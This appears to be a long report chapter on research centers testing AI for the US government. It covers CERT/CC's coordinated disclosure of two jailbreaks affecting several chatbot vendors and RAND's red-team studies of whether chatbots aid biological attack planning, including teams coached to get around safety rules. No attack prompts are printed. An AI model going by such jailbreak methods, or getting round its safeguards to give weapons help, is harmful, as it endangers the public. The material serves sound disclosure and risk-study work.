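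The live-fire event came closest to a direct test of calibration. The researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups, which used the drone with different levels of success. If soldiers calibrate their trust well, the group that saw the worst performance should trust the drone least. Mezzacappa and colleagues do not report how trust differed among the groups. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The robot malfunctioned too, and only four of its six users aligned its weapon and finished a round of practice.

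The researchers wrote a new questionnaire because they thought existing ones missed what matters in combat. Those surveys drew mainly on civilians or on young service members with little field experience. With advice from staff at the Army's academy at West Point, they asked soldiers to choose between an AI system and a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering a flank or avoiding fire on friendly troops. Soldiers answered on a scale from 1 to 5, marked statements true or false, and explained their choices.

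The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If the survey measures trust, the groups should correspond to recognizable parts of trust. Three of them made sense:

- whether the weapon worked and followed the mission plan
- whether it was negligent or dangerous
- how it compared with a soldier

The questions in the fourth group were positive about trust but counted negatively in the analysis. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust". They suspected that some questions were confusing or asked two things at once. For example, a soldier who thinks a robot is accurate but dangerous cannot give a clear answer to "Is it accurate and safe?" The analysis also used data from only 67 soldiers across three events, which is a small sample for this method.

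Better questions would solve only part of the problem, because a survey score of 4 out of 5 and a weapon's 86% success rate are on different scales and cannot be compared. Behavior is easier to compare, because testers can count how often an operator accepts a wrong label and how often the operator wastes time checking a right one. The Army recorded soldiers' performance and reliance on the weapons in the virtual environment, and it has hours of video from the field exercises, but its researchers were still analyzing the data when they published.

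### Money and later work

Public sources do not show whether the Pentagon still funds CaTE. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* reported in August 2023 that the pilot would get about $20 million. Kimberly Sablon, the official in charge, said the department would continue it through fiscal year 2024 and that she hoped to sustain it in 2025. In September 2024, Carnegie Mellon University still described the center as funded by the Defense Department. The Army researchers wrote in 2025 that "future funding" would support a full interpretation of their data, but they gave no amount.

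In June 2025, the department renewed SEI's operating contract for five years. Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Renewed Mission*, lists SEI's AI incident team among the institute's achievements, but not CaTE. That omission is weak evidence that CaTE has ended, and the renewal does not guarantee money for any particular project.

After its guidebook, the center published *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), which sets out steps for preparing data before training a model. For each step, the report gives strengths, weaknesses, preconditions and open-source tools, and it shows where a team can choose between alternatives. Its lead authors work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, so the center's work extends beyond SEI.

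In a related paper, Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes (2024) explained why data scientists should consult experts in the field where a system will be used. Suppose a team has 10,000 drone pictures from ten flights and sets aside a random fifth for testing. Many test pictures will be nearly identical to training pictures taken a second earlier, so the model will look better than it is. A pilot could point out that weather and terrain change between flights, so the team should set aside two whole flights instead. Testers who skip this step may give operators an inflated accuracy figure, and operators who believe it will trust the system too much.

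The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) and its partners approve such research for release one document at a time. For instance, SEI's *Letting Go of the Numbers* (2024), a talk on measuring AI trustworthiness, carries a document number and distribution statement A, which marks it as approved for public release. The Army held its table-top discussions in a classified space and had to screen the transcripts for sensitive information.

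### An incident team for AI

People who find a flaw in a product can report it privately to SEI's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which contacts the companies concerned and arranges a public notice. CERT/CC dates from 1988, the year of the Morris worm, an early program that spread across the internet. Carnegie Mellon University calls it the world's first computer security incident response team.

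In 2023, SEI added the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT). The team handles ordinary software bugs in AI systems, weaknesses that attackers can exploit by manipulating a model's inputs or training, and flaws that allow a combined attack on AI and conventional software. It concentrates on AI systems that defense and national security organizations use or care about, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. CERT's director said in an early interview that all the AI reports received so far were under embargo (Federal News Network, *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*).

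SEI has also studied AI as a tool for security work. In *Considerations for Evaluating Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Tasks* (2024), researchers from SEI and OpenAI argued that evaluators should give models realistic tasks, not just quiz them on security facts. Evaluations have since become much more realistic, with MITRE's OCCULT simulation in 2025 and RAND's tests of AI-assisted novices by 2026.

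### One flaw across several chatbots

In early 2025, researchers David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle reported two "jailbreaks", prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. Each jailbreak worked on several companies' products with almost the same wording. The companies therefore seemed to share a weakness, and reporting it to only one would have left the others exposed.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) gives the dates on which it contacted each company:

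| Date in 2025 | Event | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| March 6 | CERT/CC notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 50 |
| March 18 | It notified Meta | 38 |
| March 27 | DeepSeek replied | 29 |
| April 8 | It notified X, the company behind Grok | 17 |
| April 25 | It published the notice | 0 |

CERT/CC normally shows the reporter and the company a draft one to two weeks before publication, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. It also posts statements from companies that disagree. In the jailbreak notice, DeepSeek calls the problem a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. Its entry is marked "Not Affected" for the first jailbreak, but the main text lists DeepSeek among the affected products for both, and the notice doesn't establish which is right.

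The entries for the other six companies contain no statement. The notice's section on solutions, however, says that "various affected vendors" had provided statements and changed their services. Some companies may have replied privately, but a customer could not tell from the notice which chatbots had become safer. The notice also lists Microsoft's Copilot as an affected product but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified.

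CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but warned that attackers could use them to get help with weapons, drugs, phishing or malicious software. Its January notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), covered a jailbreak of a single company's chatbot. The April case was a better use of a coordinator, because one person reporting a flaw can't reasonably be expected to follow up with seven companies.

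A reporting system called FLARE-AI, which SEI staff helped develop, has since made such reports easier to send. Anyone can fill in a form, which the system converts into a standard machine-readable report and sends to the organizations the user chooses. CERT/CC and AISIRT review the reports they receive and, if warranted, arrange disclosure, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (July 2026). Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, thinks many AI flaws had probably gone unreported because there was no formal way to report them. CERT/CC writes its notices for everyone, unlike MITRE's incident-sharing scheme, which gives its reports only to members.

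### The 45-day default

CERT/CC (2000) announced its deadline in October 2000, and the rule has barely changed. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC will publish a flaw 45 days after the initial report, whether or not the companies have a fix. In its guide for people reporting flaws, the 45 days start from the first attempt to contact the company. The chatbot notice was five days late even from that later starting point.

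The policy allows several exceptions:

- CERT/CC will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw or if the threat is especially serious.
- It will allow more time if a fix requires difficult changes, such as changes to a technical standard or the core of an operating system.
- It may decline to publish at all, depending on the flaw's scope and severity and on whether CERT/CC can add anything useful.

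CERT/CC makes the final decision about its notices. The policy does not require a sponsor's approval, but sponsors are among the trusted parties that may learn of a flaw early if they can contribute to a solution. The policy does not specify whether they may also use that knowledge for other purposes, a fair concern because SEI's primary sponsor is a military department. CERT/CC also forwards reports about US government websites to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates them within the government.

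The chatbot notice carries the line "Sponsored by CISA", so the agency also helps pay for a service that may publish flaws it would prefer to keep quiet. CISA could presumably use the budget to influence the service, even without a formal vote on each notice.

### Why a deadline protects publication

Under a deadline, publication goes ahead unless someone finds a good reason to stop it, whereas case-by-case approval lets an official or company block a report simply by not answering. In the chatbot case, six of the seven companies left no public statement, so the report might still be unpublished if CERT/CC had needed written consent from all of them.

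Even fairly cooperative companies could cause long delays. If each of seven companies had an 80% chance of consenting within 45 days, independently of the others, the chance that all seven would consent in time would be only about 21% (0.8⁷). A deadline removes this problem and gives each company a reason to start fixing the flaw before customers read about it.

A set disclosure date also encourages researchers to be patient, because they know when the wait will end. CERT/CC argues that without responsible disclosure, people who find flaws often feel forced to publish them to put pressure on companies.

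The main objection is that 45 days may be too short for AI. A programmer can often repair a faulty line of code, but a company may need to retrain a model to stop a jailbreak, and users may soon find a new wording that works. Publishing the flaw then helps attackers while customers can do little about it. CERT/CC itself calls 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization. These are good reasons to leave working attack prompts out of a notice and sometimes to extend the deadline, but they don't justify indefinite secrecy, because customers still need to know that they should not rely on a chatbot's safety rules.

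The deadline also does not guarantee publication, because CERT/CC can extend it or decide not to publish. Outsiders cannot count the reports that never became notices. Still, a company that wants more time has to ask for it, and CERT/CC can refuse.

None of this applies to a flaw in a classified system. Suppose a cleared SEI researcher finds that a paint pattern hides tanks from a secret drone's target-recognition software. The researcher cannot send the details to a public coordinator, and CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure policy does not declassify them. The government decides who may see them, as it did when the Missile Defense Agency denied MIT's investigators access to the documents on Lincoln Laboratory's review.

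The boundary can also cause trouble for unclassified products. If the drone's software builds on a commercial model, the same weakness may affect a car or a security camera that uses the model. CERT/CC could handle a report about the commercial model, but only if someone could write it without revealing the secret use and the government agreed that this was possible. AISIRT's focus on defense and national security systems makes such cases more likely.

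Agencies could set a deadline for sharing flaws among users with clearances. For example, they could require that every cleared office using the same model learn of a flaw within 45 days unless a named official objects in writing. The public would still not be told, but a program could no longer leave other military users exposed simply by staying silent.

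## RAND: biological-risk studies and mixed funding

Unlike CERT/CC, which depends on government sponsors for its budget, RAND does much of its AI work with donor money and no government sponsor. RAND's four FFRDCs advise agencies on policy rather than building systems as the other hosts do. RAND worked outside these centers when it tested whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack. Since late 2023, critics have argued that one large donor gained influence over federal AI policy through RAND.

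### Government contracts and gifts

RAND's *How We're Funded* lists $469.7 million in revenue for fiscal year 2025, about 71% of it from federal agencies. Gifts and foundation grants supplied $91.4 million, or 19%, and companies supplied $2.9 million. RAND says it seeks gifts because some questions are too big, complex or new for its clients.

| Unit | Main source of funds | RAND's FY2025 revenue from that source, $ million |
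|---|---|---|
| Project Air Force | Air Force | 55.7 |
| Arroyo Center | Army | 47.1 |
| National Defense Research Institute | Office of the Secretary of War and other national security agencies | 82.1 |
| Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center | Homeland Security | 58.3 |
| Center on AI, Security, and Technology | Largely donors | 91.4 |

The figures are broken down by funding source, not by RAND unit. The Air Force may also pay for work outside Project Air Force, and the $91.4 million from donors is for RAND as a whole, including its research on health and education.

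The Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) is not an FFRDC. It grew out of two RAND units, the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. RAND describes much of CAST's research as "independently initiated and supported by donors". The center studies the security of frontier models, the computing power they need, biotechnology and AI governance. It runs a project on risk evaluation and biosecurity, called Canary, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

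RAND has become more open about who pays for its biological studies. In the first, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest credited "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" without naming a donor. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) named seven donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the investor Jaan Tallinn and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and stated that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. A third study, by Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, reached the most alarming conclusion, but RAND's web summary of it lists no funder.

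RAND separates these studies from its government work more in its accounts than in its staffing. Managers from its National Security Research Division oversaw quality checks on the 2024 study, and CAST draws researchers from across RAND.

### Fifteen teams and two chatbots

In the summer of 2023, Mouton and colleagues studied whether language models gave would-be attackers anything useful they could not find online. They recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, and divided them into teams of three to play attackers.

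The researchers wrote four scenarios, each specifying the attackers' aims, target and resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilize a region, and a private military company trying to create favorable conditions for another country's campaign.

The main experiment had twelve "red" teams, three for each scenario. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot called model A, and one had the internet and model B. The researchers assigned teams to scenarios and chatbots at random. They suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models.

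The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it. They could use only sources in English and could not use printed material or the dark web. They all received a short guide to working with a chatbot, including ways to get around its safety rules.

Eight judges scored the plans, four for biology and four for operations. The scale ran from 1, for a plan that could not possibly work, to 9, for one without flaws. After giving first scores, the judges met for two days. For each plan, the judge who had given the lowest score explained that score, then the judge who had given the highest did the same, and the others added anything those two had missed. All the judges then scored the plan again. Half the judges came from the organizations that had supplied the players, two from RAND and two from Gryphon.

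A plan's overall "viability" is √(*B* × *O*), where *B* is its average score for biology and *O* is its average for operations. Mouton and colleagues chose this formula, which penalizes lopsided plans, because an attack needs both parts to work. A plan that scores 3 on both gets 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, although both have an ordinary average of 3.

| Access | Cult | Domestic group | Regional faction | Military company | Average |
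|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.21 | 4.32 | 3.57 | 2.99 | 3.52 |
| Internet and model A | 2.87 | 5.11 | 2.37 | 4.22 | 3.64 |
| Internet and model B | 1.98 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with a chatbot scored 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. None of the plans came close to the "satisfactory" range, which began at 7.

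### How much the null result could establish

Mouton and colleagues estimated that 12 teams were enough to detect a difference of about one point, but that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would have taken ten times as many. The same statistical test applied to the 12 published scores gives a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. A large benefit from these chatbots is therefore unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

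The teams' skills seemed to matter more than their tools. The researchers added three teams to the regional scenario, all with chatbots. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, made up of people skilled at getting around chatbots' safety rules, had the highest score of all 15 teams, 5.24. Its success came mainly from careful reading of academic papers, not from the chatbot. Its score was also somewhat inflated, because only four judges marked the plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

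No team of novices worked with the internet alone, which is a serious gap because novices are the people a chatbot might help most. The novices' low scores show that a chatbot did not make them competent planners, but they might have done even worse without one.

The test measured the chatbots' safety rules as well as their knowledge. Model A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to searching the web. Model B was more willing to answer, but its users had to spend time checking what it told them. A study that only surveyed users might have reached the opposite conclusion, because the team that planned the cult's attack with model B felt it had been getting the information it needed but received the lowest score of the 12 red teams.

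RAND's summary of the findings claimed more than the experiment showed. Walsh (2024) quoted its conclusion in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that language models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might overstate the findings, because the teams had only written plans. The criticism is fair, although it applies less to the full report, in which Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They had not tested models without safety rules, and they could not tell whether the next generation of models would be good enough to help.

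Planning is also only one obstacle to a biological attack. Mouton and colleagues noted that a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years contained just 36 with biological weapons, at least half of which killed nobody. The laboratory work would probably have been harder than anything the teams attempted.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns two chatbots from 2023. RAND's early finding that AI gave novice hackers no significant help became outdated just as quickly.

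### What the researchers held back

Mouton and colleagues used no classified information, and nobody on the project needed a security clearance. They wanted to inform policy debate without helping an attacker, so they still withheld some material. The report gives the plans' scores but omits the plans themselves. It includes short excerpts from conversations with the chatbots, but the researchers rewrote the prompts to hide how they had got around the safety rules.

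They also did not name the chatbots, for a different reason. They feared that individual examples would give readers a false idea of how dangerous or good a particular model was. This is a weaker case for secrecy, because companies had given RAND access to the models, and anonymity protected the companies' reputations as well as the public's understanding. A government office choosing between two of the chatbots also could not tell which had refused more requests. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, listed all seven models they tested in 2026.

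This kind of restriction is hard for outsiders to challenge because no official decided the plans were secret, and so none can release them. Much of the field withholds evidence in the same way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that key evidence on attackers, the obstacles they face and the safety of AI models is kept confidential to prevent misuse, and that testing is often too dangerous to do at all. Researchers who disagree about the risk may therefore be unable to show each other their best evidence.

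### Can a machine teach laboratory skill?

At the end of 2024, some researchers still found the evidence reassuring. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack compared with the internet alone. A federal commission on biotechnology had reached a similar view in January 2024. One argument was that information is only the first step and causes no harm until someone makes and releases a biological agent.

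Brent and McKelvey (2025) rejected this view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that earlier assessments had relied too much on the idea of tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and cannot easily put into words. If most of the skill needed for weapons work can be written down, a chatbot may be able to teach it, but if the work depends on tacit knowledge, the chatbot's user will fail in the laboratory even with all the facts.

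The researchers first looked at people who had managed difficult technical work without formal training, including a Norwegian extremist who made explosives in 2011, and at past efforts to write down how to produce viruses. From these cases they listed the elements of success that words can convey. They then tested in conversation whether three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could supply those elements for a test case, recovering a live virus. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that models could already help motivated users develop biological weapons.

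This usefully challenges a largely untested assumption, but it does not establish how many novices would succeed. The Norwegian case involved chemistry, not biology, and one success does not show how many people tried and failed. The conversations have a similar weakness, because someone who knows the correct answer can ask the right next question and notice a mistake, while a novice might follow a wrong instruction for weeks. A better test would give novices a harmless laboratory task with comparable steps, with AI for some and only the internet for others.

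The two RAND studies addressed different questions about different models, so their findings do not flatly contradict each other. Mouton and colleagues measured whether people with chatbots wrote better plans than people without them. Brent and McKelvey checked whether newer chatbots could give accurate instructions. A chatbot could give accurate instructions that add little to what a determined reader would find in a library, but it could also save that reader months.

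Mouton and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to use biological weapons in the 1990s and failed because its members did not understand the bacterium they were working with. The case supports either side of the debate over tacit knowledge. Skeptics can take it as evidence that such work is hard even for a group with money and time. But if the cult lacked understanding more than manual skill, a knowledgeable assistant might have helped it.

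In the summary of their June 2025 working paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey called for better benchmarks but acknowledged that it might already be too late to use them to much effect. In the slightly less pessimistic December summary, they dropped that remark, recommended benchmarks as a way to reduce the risk from future models, and warned that broader measures may still be needed.

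### AI agents and biology software

Lee and colleagues studied a more recent possibility, that an AI agent might be able to run specialized biology programs for someone without the training they normally require. Biologists use these programs to design proteins and predict how they will behave. Developers have released more than 1,100 of them since 2019, according to an index that Lee and colleagues cite.

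In the first part of the study, agents built on seven leading models had to choose a suitable program for a task. Many scored close to 80% when the question described what the program should do, such as designing a protein. All scored lower when the question described a realistic project and they had to work out what kind of program it needed.

In the second part, the agents attempted simple exercises with two programs, which required them to navigate the code, recognize missing information and carry out basic operations. Most could do some of this, but few did it consistently. Many failures came from mishandled data or mistakes in working without supervision, rather than from ignorance of biology. This is only partly reassuring, because developers are improving those general skills for commercial reasons.

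The researchers also varied how much biological detail they gave the agents, to imitate users with more or less expertise. Extra detail often helped in one exercise but did not reliably help in the others, so even a trained biologist may find it hard to predict what information an agent needs.

Models that companies run on their own servers often declined risky questions, or a separate filter blocked the questions, so a low score from one of these models may reflect good safety rules more than poor ability. A user who got around the rules might see much better performance. But refusals do not explain the whole pattern, because models that answered nearly everything also did noticeably worse on realistic projects.

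Lee and colleagues used language models to grade some of the work, which is cheaper than paying biologists but can introduce errors. Four of the same researchers had cautioned in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025) that an earlier automatic grader needed a more rigorous accuracy study. Lee and colleagues checked their graders' accuracy and consistency in an appendix to the 2026 report.

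The study's conclusion is more cautious than Brent and McKelvey's. Lee and colleagues found that agents may make biology software easier for nonexperts to use, and called for more targeted tests of what agents can design. They did not test whether an agent could design a weapon. However, AI capabilities had advanced considerably since 2023. Lee and colleagues noted that, by the time of their study, leading models matched or outperformed human experts in some specialized subjects, and developers had introduced stronger protections for certain models as a result.

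RAND has since put more effort into countermeasures. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) records the proposals from a workshop RAND held with the organization Helena. In August, Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) described a RAND report with nine strategies for reducing the risk, which it presented as potentially catastrophic but manageable.

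### The grants and the executive order

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. In a summary of the story for Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described the foundation as backed by Silicon Valley billionaires and tied to AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had also become a donor to RAND. Four gifts appear in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* and the following year's page, both from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* and a later notice.

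| Date | Amount, $ million | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 5.5 | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | 10.5 | The same, plus RAND's graduate school and a center for China studies |
| April 2024 | 2.5 | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | 6.0 | Technology and Security Policy Center |

These gifts total $24.5 million, and there was at least one more, in July 2024. In each of the four cases, Open Philanthropy let RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend the money.

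President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Among other things, it required companies with the most advanced models to test whether those models could help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, and to report the results to the government. In December, Politico reported that RAND staff had helped write the order.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made the critics' fullest case in a 2024 letter to Matheny. Citing Politico, Cruz wrote that RAND personnel had given the White House "substantial" drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4 of the executive order, which covered testing and reporting. He noted that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, had made to Congress in September 2023. Alstott also oversaw the research program that included the 2023 biological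 experiment.

Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies from competition, and that RAND had personal and financial ties to those companies. Matheny had served as one of five trustees overseeing Anthropic, and Tasha McCauley, a RAND adjunct, had sat on OpenAI's board. Cruz also accused RAND of helping the administration censor social media, a charge that has little to do with RAND's AI testing.

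Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping with the order. A spokesperson later said RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. "Initial recommendations" and "substantial drafts" could describe the same documents, but "substantial drafts" suggests considerably more influence.

There is fairly strong evidence that RAND helped shape the order, but much weaker evidence that a donor directed it. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money came mainly from a married couple. There was a financial link, however, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The match between Alstott's six recommendations and the order shows that RAND and the White House agreed, but not why. It is also not clear that the rules favored established companies, because the testing requirement fell first on businesses that already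 had the most advanced models, although it might also have discouraged newcomers.

Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift partly because it admired Matheny's earlier work at IARPA, at a Georgetown University research center and in the White House. This suggests that it already trusted his judgment, so it would not have needed to give him instructions. A donor that gives no instructions can still change policy by paying for one side of a debate to have more staff and time than the other.

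Cruz asked RAND to explain its role, name the staff involved and list its relevant federal grants by September 27, 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used public-records requests to examine Matheny's earlier time in the White House, from March 2021 to June 2022. The records showed that Matheny had brought in Benjamin Buchanan to work on AI policy from the Georgetown center, which depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it.

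Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The article acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. The documents show how one network of experts moved between a donor-funded center and government, but they do not show how much of the 2023 order RAND wrote, or that Open Philanthropy asked for any part of it.

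### What donors' money buys

RAND's case for philanthropy is that it pays for work clients would not. This seems only partly true of its AI studies.

A government sponsor could easily have commissioned the 2023 biological experiment. The White House was already calling for outside experts to test AI models, and RAND's clients include a Homeland Security office for countering weapons of mass destruction. RAND wrote *Mitigating Risks at the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI and chemical and biological weapons, in response to the executive order that RAND staff had helped to draft. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) sets out research questions for the Pentagon, which would have good reason to pay for the answers.

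Donor funding probably affected the speed and openness of the 2023 experiment more than the choice of subject. RAND could start without negotiating a task with an agency, and no sponsor could delay the report the way the Army delayed RAND's study of the Iraq war.

The 2026 test of AI agents is a less obvious fit for a government sponsor. An agency that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation might hesitate to publish a comparison of seven named models and their refusals. A sponsor would have been least likely to commission Brent and McKelvey's paper, in which they challenged a federal commission's conclusion and argued that publicly available models could help someone build a weapon. A security agency that had paid for the paper might well have restricted it. But the paper has no published funding source, so it is not firm evidence of what donors made possible.

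Philanthropic funding also gives a single project more independence than it gives RAND as a whole. Homeland Security has no formal say over a donor-funded paper that criticizes its policies, but it supplies $58.3 million of RAND's revenue, and RAND's managers know this when they decide what to publish.

The gifts also make RAND dependent on its donors. An FFRDC works under a long-term agreement, but donors can stop giving at any time without explanation. Researchers hired with a gift have an interest in the next one, even if nobody asks them to change a finding. Matheny's discretion over the money keeps the donor out of individual projects, but it also makes RAND's relationship with the donor depend heavily on him.

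The January 2024 result is some evidence that RAND does not slant its findings to suit donors. A donor worried about AI risk would have found an alarming result more useful, yet RAND used gifts to publish a null one. Donors' influence over which questions RAND studies is harder to rule out. Open Philanthropy made its grants under the heading of potential risks from advanced AI. A center that relies on such grants can conduct every experiment honestly and still produce many more studies of AI's dangers than of its benefits or the drawbacks of regulating it.

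It is unclear how much RAND depends on Open Philanthropy. The $16 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2023 equals about 3% of RAND's 2025 revenue, but it could be a large share of the budget for AI research. By 2026 the biological work had several named donors, so losing any one of them would do less damage. Having several donors does less to broaden the research if they all share the same concerns.

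In 2025 the donor, Moskovitz, transferred his stake in Anthropic, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer stands to profit personally, but the charity could have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

RAND's current donor list names everyone who gave at least $100,000 in fiscal year 2025, including a fund that gave on Coefficient Giving's recommendation, but it omits the amounts. Readers therefore cannot tell how much CAST depends on any one donor. RAND could answer much of this question by publishing what each donor gives to the center.

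## Why agencies use these centers for sensitive AI testing

RAND's donors let it start a biological experiment without waiting for a government client, but most sensitive testing at the five hosts begins when an agency decides to have a system checked outside. Agencies have six main reasons to choose an FFRDC or UARC: pay and hiring, security clearances, access to rival companies' data, long experience with the agency's systems, contracts awarded without competition, and computing facilities. Some of these reasons are much weaker than others, because an agency, a commercial firm or a nonprofit evaluator can often offer the same thing.

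### Pay and hiring

Agencies compete with AI companies for good testers of AI systems, and civil-service pay makes it hard to hire them. Contractor-run centers are free of many federal limits on pay and hiring, which is the oldest argument for having them. There is stronger evidence that agencies hire badly than that the centers hire well.

Pentagon officials who reviewed the department's research organizations in 2026 concluded that slow, difficult hiring discouraged younger skilled people, according to Defense News' *The Pentagon’s research infrastructure is deteriorating, study finds* (2026). The department also shed 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 without consistently analyzing the effects, according to a congressional audit described in Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026).

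On May 27, 2025, the defense secretary ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons to cut its staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by statute. GAO found that the office was still analyzing its workforce and workload in June 2026.

Freedom from civil-service rules gives the centers an advantage only over agencies, since commercial firms can match or exceed the centers' pay and nonprofit evaluators are also free of those rules. The government could reduce this advantage by changing its own policies. Congress has given the Pentagon's main in-house laboratories special legal powers, but the 2026 reviewers found that the laboratories could not fully use them. The centers also face staffing limits, since Congress caps staff time at the defense FFRDCs and MITRE laid off staff in 2025.

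### Clearances and secure rooms

Testers who work with classified data need clearances and a room built to prevent eavesdropping, and such rooms are scarce. The Ronald Reagan Institute's *2026 NSIB Report Card* (2026), an annual assessment of American defense innovation, estimates that more than half of these rooms in the United States do not meet the standard for blocking stray electronic signals. It warns that the shortage will soon delay sensitive programs.

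A center that already has suitable rooms and cleared staff can start a classified test sooner than a start-up or a small nonprofit. It has less of an advantage over a large defense contractor, which needs both for its ordinary business, and none over an intelligence agency. Security clearance backlogs slow the centers too, and were among the problems the Pentagon's reviewers found across its research organizations.

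The gap may also narrow because Congress has authorized a national network of classified facilities that companies could share. The Ronald Reagan Institute wants the Pentagon to build it urgently. A nonprofit that could rent a secure room by the week would still need staff with security clearances, but it would no longer have to pay for its own building.

### Rival companies' secrets

The Army might want to compare target-recognition software from two companies. Neither company would willingly show its code and failure records to a competitor, but an FFRDC can be given access because it is barred from using them to compete.

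Even some critics of the centers accept this argument. The Defense Business Board, a group of business leaders who advise the Pentagon, concluded in 2016 that companies could provide most of the technical services that had once required an FFRDC. But Gallo reports that the board also listed sound reasons to keep using the centers, including avoiding conflicts of interest and giving testers access to competing companies' confidential information.

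The Professional Services Council, the trade association for government services contractors, argued in 2012 that a 2009 law on weapons purchasing had produced a sizable number of private engineering firms without conflicts of interest. A firm that tests AI but does not sell it could promise confidentiality to the companies whose systems it tests. But after seeing their data, the firm could start selling AI or be sold to a new owner, whereas an FFRDC's restrictions last as long as its agreement.

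Congress has also worried about conflicts of interest at the centers themselves. In the defense authorization act for 2016, it told the Pentagon to review whether technical advisers, including FFRDCs and UARCs, gained an unfair advantage from orders awarded without competition. GAO found in 2019 that all five of the Pentagon's study and analysis centers, three of them RAND's, had conflict-of-interest policies that met the rules. That finding does not cover Lincoln Laboratory, SEI or MITRE.

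Like these centers, agencies do not compete with AI companies, so they can also ask to see the companies' confidential information. Software may eventually give companies less reason to care who tests their models. CAISI has an agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined to develop ways of evaluating AI without exposing confidential data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. In principle, such methods could let a tester obtain a model's scores without seeing its weights, and without the company seeing the test questions.

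### Long experience with a sponsor's systems

An engineer who has worked on a ship's radar for 15 years will know that it behaves oddly in heavy rain, and will test new AI software for the radar in those conditions. Federal rules encourage long agreements with FFRDCs partly so that centers build this kind of knowledge and can respond quickly when a sponsor needs help.

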